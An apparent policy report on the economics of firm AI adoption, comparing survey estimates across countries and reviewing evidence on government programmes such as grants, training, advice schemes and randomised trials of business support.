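A(t) is the share of firms that have adopted by time t, K is the share that will eventually adopt, and b is the speed of adoption. The midpoint, t₀, is when adoption reaches half of K and is growing fastest. The constant e is about 2.718.

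Adoption reaches 10% of its final level when e^(−b(t − t₀)) equals 9, which happens ln 9 ÷ b years before the midpoint. It reaches 90% the same number of years after the midpoint. Going from 10% to 90% therefore takes 2 × ln 9 ÷ b years, or about 4.39/b.

Suppose 80% of a country's accountancy firms will eventually use AI agents, the midpoint is the start of 2030, and b is 0.5 a year. Going from 10% to 90% of that final level takes 4.39 ÷ 0.5, or 8.8 years. Adoption would rise from 8% of firms in mid-2025 to 72% in spring 2034. The table shows what would happen if a policy changed one of the three parameters.

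| Change | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| K rises from 80% to 90% | 45% | 83% | 90% |
| b rises from 0.5 to 0.6, starting in 2026 | 48% | 77% | 80% |
| t₀ comes a year earlier | 50% | 76% | 80% |

A government could raise K, the final share, by making AI useful to firms that currently have no use for it. It could raise b by helping firms learn from one another, or bring t₀ forward by settling a legal question that makes everyone wait. Starting a year earlier gives the best result in 2030, but by 2035 raising K matters more. The Brookings briefing suggests that K may be a constraint, because many small American firms say AI is "not applicable" to their business.

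### What official surveys show

The United States has the most frequent official data. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a sample of employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the bureau's results. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms whether they use any of several AI technologies. So does Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, but it leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff.

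| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms surveyed | 25.0%, early November 2026 | 29%, June 2026 | 20.0%, 2025 |
| Firms with 250 or more staff | 40.7%, October 2026 | 49%, June 2026 | 41%, 2024 |
| Information and communication firms | 39.7%, May 2026 | 58%, June 2026 | over 60%, 2025 |

Large firms everywhere use AI more than small ones, but the smallest firms use it more than their size would suggest. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an average of 23.3% of American firms with one to four employees used AI in the period to early October, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. Many of the smallest firms are new and have no established way of working to replace.

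AI use varies by sector and by country. In May, 33.9% of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In Britain, the figure for construction was 13%. Rates in the EU ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42.0% in Denmark in 2025, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Part of this variation may come from the countries' different mixes of industries. The EU average has risen from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu.

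Most firms that use AI do not use it much. The ONS found that 10% of British adopters with ten or more staff used it extensively. The average adopter used 1.6 types of AI technology in June 2026, up from 1.4 in late 2023, although the share of firms of that size using any AI had risen from 12% to 35%. In America, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper.

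### Why estimates run from 18% to 78%

Reputable surveys put AI adoption in the US at the end of 2025 anywhere from 18% to 78%, depending on what they measured. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI.

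The executives' figure is higher partly because it gives more weight to large employers. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten staff each and one with 1,000. If 20 of the small firms and the large one use AI, 21% of firms have adopted it, but those firms employ 60% of workers. Employment in America is also concentrated in large firms. Those with 250 or more staff make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

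Allen thinks such differences probably explain much of the gap. However, weighting the Census Bureau's results by employment raises them only from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Most of the gap between 18% and 78% must therefore come from something else, such as who answered and what they counted as AI. Executives may know about projects that other respondents don't, and some executives may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

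The question's wording also has a large effect. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When it asked about "any business function" instead, the figure rose to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The change raised reported use by 159% among manufacturers but only 47% among professional services firms, presumably because a factory that used AI to write its advertisements had previously answered no. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with a presidential order. The overall rate was 24.6% in the last survey before this change and 24.2% in the first one after, so the new name has not had an obvious effect.

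Two British government surveys found similar levels of AI adoption but different growth rates. The ONS found that use among firms of all sizes rose by eight percentage points in the year to June 2026, to 29% (ONS, *Business insights and impact on the UK economy*, 2026). A separate survey found that use had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, 2026). For the latest round of that survey, researchers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, 2026). A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the different growth rates.

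Private estimates are higher still. In September 2026, 55.9% of the American businesses in data from Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), a FRED Blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes this as more than half of "all businesses", but the data cover only Ramp's customers. The consulting firm McKinsey found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that over a third of these respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

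These measures serve different purposes. A business ministry that wants to help small firms needs to know what share of firms use AI. A finance ministry that worries about income tax needs to know how many workers use AI and how much of their work it does. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms with ten or more staff reported using it. The difference is probably due partly to people using AI for study and partly to staff using it without telling their employer.

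### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies can see what people do with their products, which no survey can show. Anthropic publishes an index of how people use its Claude models. According to the Brookings briefing, use per person is much higher in rich countries such as Singapore and Canada. People in high-use countries use Claude for a wider range of tasks and more often work with it, while people in low-use countries use it more for coding and more often hand over whole tasks.

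However, a company's data cover only its own customers. Programmers are especially keen on Claude, so data on its use overstate how much AI use is coding. Leaving some customers out of a study can skew its results as much. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI staff wrote with academic economists, found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. But it covered only consumer accounts, not those that employers pay for, where most messages are presumably about work.

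The companies also decide what to count. In a count of conversations, an agent spending six hours preparing a firm's accounts carries the same weight as a student asking for the capital of Peru. Counting tokens would be better, but it would make a wordy model look more useful than a concise one. A company also cannot tell from a conversation whether anyone used the answer. Governments could ask several companies for figures based on a common definition, broken down by industry, and check them against a survey. This would also make it harder for a company to publish only favorable statistics.

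### Will organisations slow AI down?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They separate progress in AI models from the development of useful products and from the changes that people and organisations must make to benefit. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. Before a hospital lets a model that passes medical exams choose treatments, it has to find out how the system fails, decide who is liable and retrain its staff. These steps take time even when the model improves. They also cite an estimate that people used generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, even though 40% of American adults had tried it.

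Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Today's models need a lot of tedious work before a firm can use them, but he expects AI that can join a company like a new remote employee, read its documents and take over a job. Firms already know how to give work to new employees, so they would have little to reorganise. AI use could then jump suddenly, because firms would skip the work that today's models require.

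The speed at which firms are adopting AI counts against a slow transition. Fitting the adoption curve to the US figures for mid-November 2025 and early October 2026 gives the following results for different final levels of adoption.

| Assumed final share (K) | Speed (b) | Time from 10% to 90% of final level | Forecast for October 2027 | Forecast for October 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of firms | 0.69 a year | 6.4 years | 33% | 44% |
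| 90% of firms | 0.52 a year | 8.5 years | 35% | 58% |

Electric motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1899 and half around 1920. If their final share was 100%, the same calculation implies that they took 31 years to go from 10% to 90%. AI is therefore spreading about four times as fast, although two survey results are very little data for fitting a curve. The table also shows why forecasters disagree. The two curves are so close in 2027 that it will be hard to tell from the survey which is right, but they differ by 14 percentage points in 2029.

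The comparison with electricity is unfair in one respect, because it sets electricity's share of factory power against the share of firms that used AI at all in a two-week period. Time spent using AI is a closer match. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is less than 4% of a 40-hour week and close to electric motors' share of factory power in 1899. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The data on hours of use support Narayanan and Kapoor, but they leave out work that AI agents do unsupervised.

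The pattern of job losses also fits their view that reorganisation has to come first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions and spent more on changing their operations were more likely to report cutting jobs. After accounting for those changes, it found no significant link between workers' use of AI for individual tasks and job cuts. These findings are correlational, and only 2% of firms reported AI-related cuts.

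None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, because AI that can take over a whole job is not yet in general use. Two-thirds of American adopters used AI only to assist with tasks, and leading models still fall short of professional standards on much real work. According to Negele and colleagues, early studies of agents in offices were inconclusive. Some researchers who found little benefit blamed disorganized company data, which also hampers new human employees, although they can ask coworkers for help.

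His argument would gain support if firms that had bought agents began to replace whole jobs without first changing their procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would be weakened if AI came to do a quarter of all office work within three or four years. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected neither. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Firms have been good at predicting their own use of AI over shorter periods, though the effects of technology they have not yet tried are harder to predict. Around the turn of the year, American firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and in late July 21.8% were.

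### Does spreading AI matter more than inventing it?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain economic power by spreading general-purpose technologies widely, more than by inventing them or dominating a new industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who introduced new machinery in many industries. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms in other industries adopted computers more widely, and Japan did not overtake the United States. Ding concludes that governments should care less about a few brilliant laboratories and more about training people who can apply the technology.

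Ding's argument rests on a small sample of three industrial revolutions, and the United States had other advantages, including a huge domestic market. The argument also assumes that a country can obtain what others invent. That was broadly true of machine tools, but when the American directive took two Anthropic models offline in June, any country that had built its industry on them would have needed a substitute. Open models reduce this risk because nobody can withdraw them.

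Another objection is that some benefits go to whoever has a capability first. A government that learns of a weakness in encryption before its rivals can exploit it or repair its own systems, even if ordinary businesses never use the model that found it. And if AI speeds up AI research, a small lead in invention could grow before other countries catch up. Ding's theory is about long-run economic strength, so it could be correct and still be a poor guide for a defence ministry.

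The data from 2026 cannot yet test the theory, because different measures put different countries ahead. Among workers, 43% use AI in the United States and 36% in Britain, with lower rates in France, Germany and Italy, according to Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis figures cited by the ONS. Among firms with ten or more staff, Britain appears to be ahead. Its rate was 35% in June, while most American firms of that size were in groups with rates of 22% to 28% in October. The American question covers only the past two weeks, which may explain part of the gap. Microsoft ranks the United States 21st for the share of people who use AI. To find out whether it was falling behind, a government would first need other countries to ask their firms the same question.

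## How governments encourage firms to adopt AI, and whether it works

Many firms are taking up AI without help from government. In Britain, the share using it rose by eight percentage points in the year to June 2026, so about one in ten of the firms not using AI a year earlier had started. To work, a government programme has to raise adoption faster than that trend. Counting the participants who now use AI does not show that it did, because some would have started anyway.

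An accountancy firm with 12 staff might not adopt AI for several reasons. The partners may not know what AI could do for them, or may have nobody who can use it well. They may be short of money, or worried about breaking client confidentiality rules. Each obstacle calls for a different policy. A grant, for example, will not help partners who can't think of a use for the software.

### Information and skills

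The obstacle British firms report most often is that they have not identified a use for AI. According to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026), 71% of firms cite this and 60% cite limited skills. Ministers appointed the eight AI Champions to write adoption plans for Britain's priority industries. Katie Gallagher, the champion for digital and technology firms, is working with the trade body techUK on a library of examples. Chris Dungey, who covers advanced manufacturing, proposed "Lighthouse Factories" that would use AI throughout their operations and show their suppliers how they did it.

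A demonstration is cheap and can reach many firms, but it fails if the example is too different from the visitor's own business. *Made Smarter Adoption Programme Final Impact Evaluation* (Barrett 2025, with the research company Ipsos) gives examples from a British programme that helps small manufacturers adopt digital technology. One firm rethought its production after seeing automation at a Siemens site. A steel fabricator visited a technology centre in Coventry but saw machines better suited to mass production than to its bespoke work.

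Training deals with the shortage of skills. The usual argument for subsidising it is that employers may spend too little on training because rivals can hire the people they train. The British government aims to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030, mainly through free online courses that it offers with technology companies. It had delivered more than 1.7 million courses by April 2026. One person can take several courses, so the number of people trained may be lower, and the count does not measure whether they work differently.

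Free courses can also promote particular suppliers. A company that teaches people to use AI has a reason to teach them its own product, and learners may then ask their employers to buy it. Governments can reduce this risk by paying for courses in which learners try the same task on several products.

### Grants and tax relief

A firm that tries an unproven tool bears the whole cost, while its competitors can learn from the result for nothing. Governments use grants and tax relief to share that cost. The main objection is that they also pay firms that would have adopted anyway. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

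Cost per additional adopter = g ÷ a

Here g is the average grant and a is the share of recipients that would not have adopted AI without the grant. Suppose a government gives £2,000 each to 1,000 firms, and 800 of them would have bought the software anyway. The government has spent £2 million to gain 200 adopters, so each additional adopter cost £10,000. If only 5% of recipients needed the grant, that cost rises to £40,000. Officials rarely know a, and asking recipients is unreliable because they have a reason to say the grant was decisive.

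Grants can also speed up a purchase or make it larger. About half of the participants in Made Smarter, the manufacturing programme, said they would have gone ahead more slowly without it. But a grant that brings a purchase forward by a year produces only one extra year of benefits, so officials should not credit it with the equipment's lifetime benefits.

Made Smarter's grants covered up to half of a project's cost, up to £20,000. A grant could make a difference to a furniture maker buying a digital measuring device for a saw. But the maximum grant was only 5% of the £400,000 that another firm expected to spend on a new system for running the business, and a textile manufacturer that wanted a custom-built robot called it "totally inadequate". Small grants therefore help most with small purchases, even though the largest gains from a general-purpose technology usually come from reorganising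 the whole business.

Tax relief needs fewer officials, because every eligible firm can claim it. Singapore's 2026 budget let firms deduct 400% of their AI spending from taxable profits, on up to S$50,000 of spending a year. At the country's 17% company tax rate, a firm that spends S$50,000 saves S$34,000 in tax, or 68% of what it spent, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction.

A deduction is worth much less to a firm with no taxable profit, and many young firms make none. Tax officials must also decide what counts as AI when ordinary office software includes it. An earlier Singaporean scheme gave the same 400% deduction for IT and automation equipment, among other things. The government let it expire in 2018 in favour of more targeted support, after some businesses had made false claims.

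### Advisers and sector plans

An adviser who visits a firm can find problems that its managers have overlooked. One drinks manufacturer was losing 4 to 5% of its barrels every year because it tracked them by hand. Made Smarter helped the company work out what the losses cost, choose radio tags to track the barrels, and estimate how soon the tags would pay for themselves. The grant then cut that time from two or three years to between one and one and a half. At the accountancy firm, an adviser might discover that staff spend more time chasing clients for missing receipts than preparing accounts.

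Visits are expensive, so they reach few firms. Made Smarter reached 4% of the small and medium-sized manufacturers in its five regions. Some participants also had trouble finding an adviser who knew about AI. The advice has to be independent of suppliers, or the government is paying for them to promote their products.

Sector plans are meant for problems that one firm can't solve alone, such as agreeing what a trainee should learn. They can also take account of differences between firms. In the British government's research, 81% of finance and real estate firms named unclear regulation as a significant barrier. High cost was a barrier for 90% of large organisations, perhaps because they plan bigger projects, but for only 72% of the smallest businesses. This difference is a reason to doubt that small firms mainly need money.

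The people who know an industry well enough to write its plan usually have a stake in it. Shaheen Sayed, the champion for professional and business services, is a senior executive at Accenture, which sells advice on adopting AI. Established companies may also ask for standards that they already meet and newcomers do not. Ministers can limit the influence of these interests by treating the plans as advice, as the British government has done, and by consulting small firms and customers before acting on them.

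### Data, computing and regulation

Some firms could use AI but have too little data. A small drug developer, for example, may have records from a few hundred patients when it needs many thousands. David Hallett, the life sciences champion, proposed a consortium to pool data from several sources and let researchers run models on health service data in secure environments. Such schemes can stall because the companies with the best data have the least to gain from sharing it, and because patients may object to how their records are used.

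Public investment in computing helps a narrower group, the researchers and companies that train models. According to the UK government, Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.) The accountancy firm would use a model over the internet for a monthly fee, so a national supercomputer would make little difference to it.

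In 2025 Shanghai announced vouchers to help firms that use AI as well as those that build it: 600 million yuan for computing power, 300 million for using AI models and 100 million for buying data. Vouchers lower a firm's running costs while they last, but a firm that has found no profitable use for AI by the time they run out will probably stop using it.

Firms also hold back because they don't know whether a use of AI is legal. Regulators can explain how existing rules apply, or run a *sandbox*, in which a few firms try a product under supervision, sometimes with a rule relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority runs one with the chip company Nvidia that gives firms data, technical expertise and regulatory support. A sandbox helps only its participants unless the regulator turns what it learns into guidance or new rules for everyone. Relaxing a rule can also expose customers to the harm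 the rule was meant to prevent.

The British government's plans for a sandbox covering the whole economy appear to have become more modest. In January 2026 it described the proposed AI Growth Lab as a way to supervise products that current regulation hinders. By June the plan was for an "advisory" lab, starting with legal services, that would give firms practical information on adopting AI while complying with regulations. This would help a law firm that wrongly believes a tool is illegal, but not one whose plans the law prevents.

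### Government as first customer

A new product has no record of success, so cautious firms wait for someone else to try it. A government can buy it first, which gives the supplier income and a customer that others can consult. Britain has designed tenders meant to produce AI tools at regional scale within six months, and given companies a single point of contact in the Incubator for AI. But a product built around one ministry's procedures may be of little use to anyone else.

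Governments that encourage AI adoption often also try to build up national AI companies. Britain's BridgeAI programme, which supports firms that adopt AI, will offer grants from a £100 million fund to British AI companies and businesses that apply together to test tools in real operations. The EU's strategy encourages public bodies to "buy European". These policies work against adoption whenever a foreign product is better or cheaper, because the firm must choose between the subsidy and the tool it prefers.

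A country may still want domestic suppliers, particularly after the American export-control directive that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June. But if a scheme is also meant to support those suppliers, officials cannot judge it by adoption alone. Funding the two aims from separate budgets would let Parliament see how much each one costs.

### National targets and results

Governments combine these policies in different ways, and they have set very different kinds of target.

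| Programme | Main target | Closest available result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Fastest adoption in the G7 | 29% of firms used AI in June 2026 |
| EU Apply AI Strategy, 2025 | 75% of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030 (an earlier EU target) | 20.0% of firms used AI in 2025 |
| China's AI Plus, 2025 | Over 70% "penetration" of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | 515 million people used generative AI in June 2025, before the initiative began |
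| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | No numerical target for firms | 25.0% of firms used AI in early November 2026, according to the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey |
| Singapore's grants, tax relief and advice | No single target | 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms used AI in 2024, up from 4.2% in 2023 |

None of the results in the table shows what a programme achieved. They are national figures, which would have changed without it.

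Britain has published the most detail on what it has delivered. The government accepted 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations in full, according to Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, and in January 2026 it reported that it had met 38 of the 50. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that only half of the recommendations on regulation had been met. Meeting a recommendation means the government did what it promised, whether or not firms changed. Some of the actions were substantial, such as helping hospitals use AI on 2.4 million chest X-rays, a third of the total, while others were early steps, such as choosing sites for data centres. The trade body techUK responded with *Delivery must now be the focus of the UK’s AI Opportunities Action* (2026).

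The plan's main support for firms is BridgeAI, which began in 2023. Innovate UK's *Bridging the AI divide* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the programme had supported more than 5,000 organisations and awarded £74.6 million to over 820 projects. That is about £91,000 a project. Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so the programme had reached about one in 280 of them, even if every organisation it supported was a business. Innovate UK reports case studies of successful projects, but the headline figures count activity and do not show what firms would have done without the programme. Innovate UK also found that limited data, lack of trust and complicated regulation still kept firms from moving AI from pilots into everyday use.

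In June 2026 the government responded to the champions' plans with a package of more than £200 million. It includes £20 million for an alliance of employers and trade unions to redesign entry-level jobs, which Gallagher had proposed. The economist Simon Johnson will chair a new institute that tracks AI's effects on jobs and growth, using data that companies have agreed to share. The government did not say which of the champions' other proposals it would pay for, and the plan for financial services had not yet appeared.

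In the same reply, ministers say they still want Britain to be the fastest adopter in the G7, but that the real gains come from "deep adoption", in which a firm redesigns its work around AI. These goals could conflict, and an adoption rate measures only the first goal. If the accountancy firm's partners use a chatbot to write one email, they can count as adopters without changing anything that matters to their clients.

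The AI adoption rate a government reports can depend heavily on how often firms must use AI to count as adopters. In a survey of tax advisory firms in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), 61% of firms with more than 11 employees used generative AI at least occasionally, but only 24% used it often or always. Among firms with three or fewer employees, about 16% used it often or always.

Adoption rates are easy to collect and compare, and they measure a first step that every firm has to take. They work better as a measure of progress than as a target, because the easiest way for officials to raise the rate is to persuade as many firms as possible to use AI a little. A target for the share of firms that have redesigned a main process around AI would be harder to measure but closer to what ministers want.

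The EU's 75% target has a bigger flaw, because a firm can count towards it by using cloud computing and no AI. The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, published in October 2025, focuses on industries from pharmaceuticals to farming. It directs about €1 billion from existing EU programmes to AI and turns a network of regional advice centres into "experience centres" where firms can see and test AI. Because most of the money was already in the budget, officials judging the strategy's effect would have to compare its results with those of whatever the same programmes would otherwise have funded.

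China's cabinet, the State Council, announced the AI Plus initiative in August 2025 to cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council did not define "penetration", its measure of AI adoption, so a phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as an agent that runs a warehouse. A later plan for manufacturing has more concrete targets for 2027, including 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications. Local officials can meet all these targets without any factory becoming more productive, and they have a strong reason to report success.

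The American plan of July 2025 relies less on subsidies. It attributes slow adoption in industries such as healthcare to distrust, complex regulation and a lack of clear standards. It proposes regulatory sandboxes, and that NIST bring industries together to write standards and measure how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks. It also proposes that the Treasury clarify that employers can pay for some AI training tax-free. This approach avoids paying firms that would have adopted AI anyway, but it offers little to a small firm that doesn't know where to begin.

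Singapore does the most to steer small firms toward particular products. Its Productivity Solutions Grant pays up to half the cost of software and equipment from an approved list, which includes products designed for shops, restaurants and builders. Small firms' use of AI more than tripled in one year, from 4.2% to 14.5%. The grant may not explain all of this rise, because chatbots were spreading quickly everywhere at the time, and use among larger Singaporean firms, which need less help, also rose from 44% to 62.5%.

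### Subsidies that firms did not take

In January 2022 Britain launched Help to Grow: Digital, a £296 million scheme that resembled Singapore's grant. It covered half the cost of approved software for small firms, up to £5,000, and the government intended it to reach 100,000 firms in about three and a half years. The government closed it after 13 months. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) found that the scheme had received 1,507 applications and issued 1,377 vouchers, of which firms had redeemed 830. The redeemed vouchers amounted to less than 1% of the target, and under 3% of the number expected by then at an even pace.

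Many firms had never heard of the scheme. At first it covered only accounting and customer management software, and firms could not easily use the voucher to add users. Officials worried about fraud after scandals over Covid-19 support, so they were slow to admit suppliers and products. Ministers had also assumed that price was a major obstacle, but many of the firms that applied already knew what software they wanted. The scheme did little for the firms it had been designed for, which did not know where to start.

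In a follow-up survey, 75% of respondents said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. If that were true of everyone who redeemed one, about 620 firms would have adopted software because of the scheme. But only 106 firms answered, 9% of those invited, and firms that had benefited may have been more likely to reply.

Two years later, the government repeated some of these mistakes with AI. The Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, which opened in April 2024, offered to pay up to half the cost of AI training for small firms in professional and business services. Ipsos' *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) is one of the few evaluations of support specifically for AI.

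| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Firms supported | 2,000 | 181 claimed |
| Grants paid | £7.4 million | £381,096 |
| Evaluation design | Randomised trial | Surveys and interviews, with later analysis of official data |

The government approved 327 firms for training grants, but 45% never claimed them. Firms had to find their own courses, and some couldn't. Others waited so long for a decision that the training was no longer available. Firms that did claim received about £2,100 on average. The government had also set aside £150,000 for evaluation, equal to almost 40% of the total it paid in grants.

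The fund also reached many firms that were already committed to AI training. Most of the employees who answered the survey had received other AI training in the previous year, and about half already used AI every day. These proportions are rough because Ipsos received only 73 replies from employers and 106 from employees. Too few firms applied for the planned randomised trial, which makes it much harder to tell whether subsidised training leads firms to use AI more. Analysts will later use official records to compare the firms' productivity, but 181 firms may be too few to show an effect unless it is very large.

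### Why keen firms make schemes look successful

Made Smarter did not have this problem. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, more than 1,400 manufacturers worked with its advisers to write a plan for new technology, 60% more than expected. In an earlier study, CIIP, a policy group at the University of Cambridge, found that 97% of participating firms that adopted digital technologies reported benefits. *Made Smarter-backed manufacturers deliver £242m economic boost for North West*, an article in the industry magazine PWE, covers 334 projects, but the £242 million and the 1,550 new jobs it reports are forecasts.

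Barrett tested such claims by comparing participants with three groups of firms in official data. Participants had 16.3% higher turnover on average over five years, and 12.5% more employees, than manufacturers of similar size, industry and past growth. But they had been growing faster than those firms before they joined.

The second comparison was between participants and firms that had contacted the programme but dropped out before receiving much help. There were 1,681 participants and 731 dropouts, according to Ipsos' *MSA programme Evaluation*. The third comparison was between firms that joined early and firms that joined later. Both comparisons were limited to firms that were interested enough to get in touch, and neither showed a statistically significant effect on turnover or employment.

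The programme may still have made firms more efficient. In the third year after joining, participants appeared to produce 38 to 51% more per worker than the comparison firms. Barrett considered this implausible, because it would mean over £1 billion of extra output from a programme that cost £19.8 million. Fewer than 10% of the firms in the analysis had reached their third year. Participants' ratings of their own digital readiness rose by 0.6 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.4 points for firms that had dropped out. So the programme may account for only about 0.2 points of the increase, though the evaluation attributes more to it.

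Randomised trials avoid this problem. Innovation Growth Lab's *Seeds and saplings* (2026) followed firms in two British trials for four or five years. One trial offered training and coaching for managers, and the other offered vouchers to work with outside experts on an innovative project. The table compares the results with those from Made Smarter.

| Scheme | Participants compared with similar firms | Result with a better control group |
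|---|---|---|
| Made Smarter | 16.3% higher turnover | No significant effect |
| Management training and coaching, 546 firms | £453,000 more turnover over four years | Less turnover, not significant |
| Innovation vouchers, 1,463 firms | £478,000 more turnover over five years | £114,000 more turnover, not significant |

In all three cases, participants did much better than similar firms, but most or all of the difference disappeared in the better comparison. The schemes had attracted firms that were going to do well anyway. The support may still have helped, since firms' fortunes varied so much that the trials could have detected only a very large effect. Firms that received innovation vouchers later won £55,500 more in other public innovation funding, a statistically significant difference.

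A larger trial did find an effect. From 2014 the Growth Vouchers Programme offered small firms vouchers for half the cost of business advice, up to £2,000. *Does subsidising business advice improve firm performance?* (Nunez Chaim, Overman and Riom, 2024) studied 15,207 firms to which the programme offered subsidised advice at random. Turnover rose by 8.2% among firms that used the voucher, but the gain lasted only a year and the number of jobs did not change. Only one in three firms used their voucher, according to What Works Growth's *Lessons for business support schemes from a large RCT in the UK*.

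Firms chose the subject of the advice, and turnover rose only among those that chose sales and marketing. Far fewer chose digital technology, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect there, but it does not support the idea that a small subsidy for digital advice makes firms grow. Most firms that used the advice served local customers, so much of their extra turnover probably came from nearby competitors.

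The trial also showed how an adviser can affect take-up. Applicants first had their needs assessed online, by telephone or in person. More dropped out when they had to speak to an adviser, but those who spoke to one were much more likely to use any voucher they received.

The American Manufacturing Extension Partnership has the longest record. It has advised small manufacturers since the late 1980s and has centres in every state. Firms usually pay part of the cost. Census Bureau economist Jarmin (1999) found that from 1987 to 1992, productivity grew between 3.4% and 16% more in plants that used such services than in other plants. Lipscomb and colleagues (2018) found generally positive effects on productivity from 2002 to 2007, most consistently in firms with fewer than 20 staff. They also found better survival over a longer period.

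These studies adjust for differences between firms but did not assign help at random, so the results could again partly reflect which firms were eager to take part. The partnership's own figures are less convincing. Clients reported that it had helped create or keep about 108,000 jobs in 2024, when it received about $175 million of federal money. That would be around $1,600 of federal money per job, far less than in most job programmes. The Trump administration proposed ending the federal funding in its 2026 budget.

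### Improving management instead

A badly run firm may gain little from a new tool. The British government cites evidence that the best-managed firms are about ten times as likely to adopt AI as others. Good managers may be quicker to adopt anything useful, so this does not prove that better management causes adoption. An experiment in India gives stronger evidence that advice can improve management, but not that better management leads firms to adopt AI.

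*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) studied 17 large textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month assessing plants in every firm. They then spent four more months in a randomly chosen group of 14 plants, helping managers adopt 38 routines, such as recording defects and maintaining machines on a schedule. The other six plants in the experiment received only the assessment. Within a year, productivity in the 14 plants rose by 17% relative to the other six.

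Many owners had not introduced these routines because they did not know about them or did not believe the routines would be profitable. When the researchers returned about nine years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the new routines but were still clearly better managed than the others. The routines had spread to other plants in the same firms, but rarely to other firms.

This result is more encouraging than those of the British trials, perhaps because the help consisted of months of full-time consulting rather than a £2,000 voucher. But the study covered only 20 plants, in firms whose owners had agreed to take part. Few governments could afford to give that much help to every small firm, and many British firms already use the basic routines.

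Britain's Help to Grow: Management is a cheaper attempt at the same thing. Leaders of small firms pay £750 for 12 weeks of training at a business school, with a mentor and a module on digital technology. The government first planned to reach 30,000 in three years, then cut the target to 10,000. According to Ipsos' *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2026), 9,847 had taken part by March 2025. The evaluation found that participating firms were more likely to survive, but it found no significant effect on growth or productivity. The official data ended in March 2023, less than two years after the first course began, so it is too early to conclude that the training failed to raise productivity.

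### Who gains and who loses

A scheme that raises average productivity can still leave some firms and workers worse off. Otis and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen group of small business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser they could consult by text message. On average, the adviser made no difference to business results. Owners who had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. GPT-4 is now old, and a newer model might give better advice. But if the pattern holds, giving every firm the same chatbot would widen the gap between stronger and weaker firms.

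Gains can also differ between workers in the same firm. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telephone sales experiment with 3,144 customers and 40 sales staff. A chatbot spoke to some customers first and passed on only those who seemed interested. This saved routine work, but the less skilled staff took longer over each call because they no longer got the easy ones. Managers who judged them by speed alone would have thought they had got worse at their jobs.

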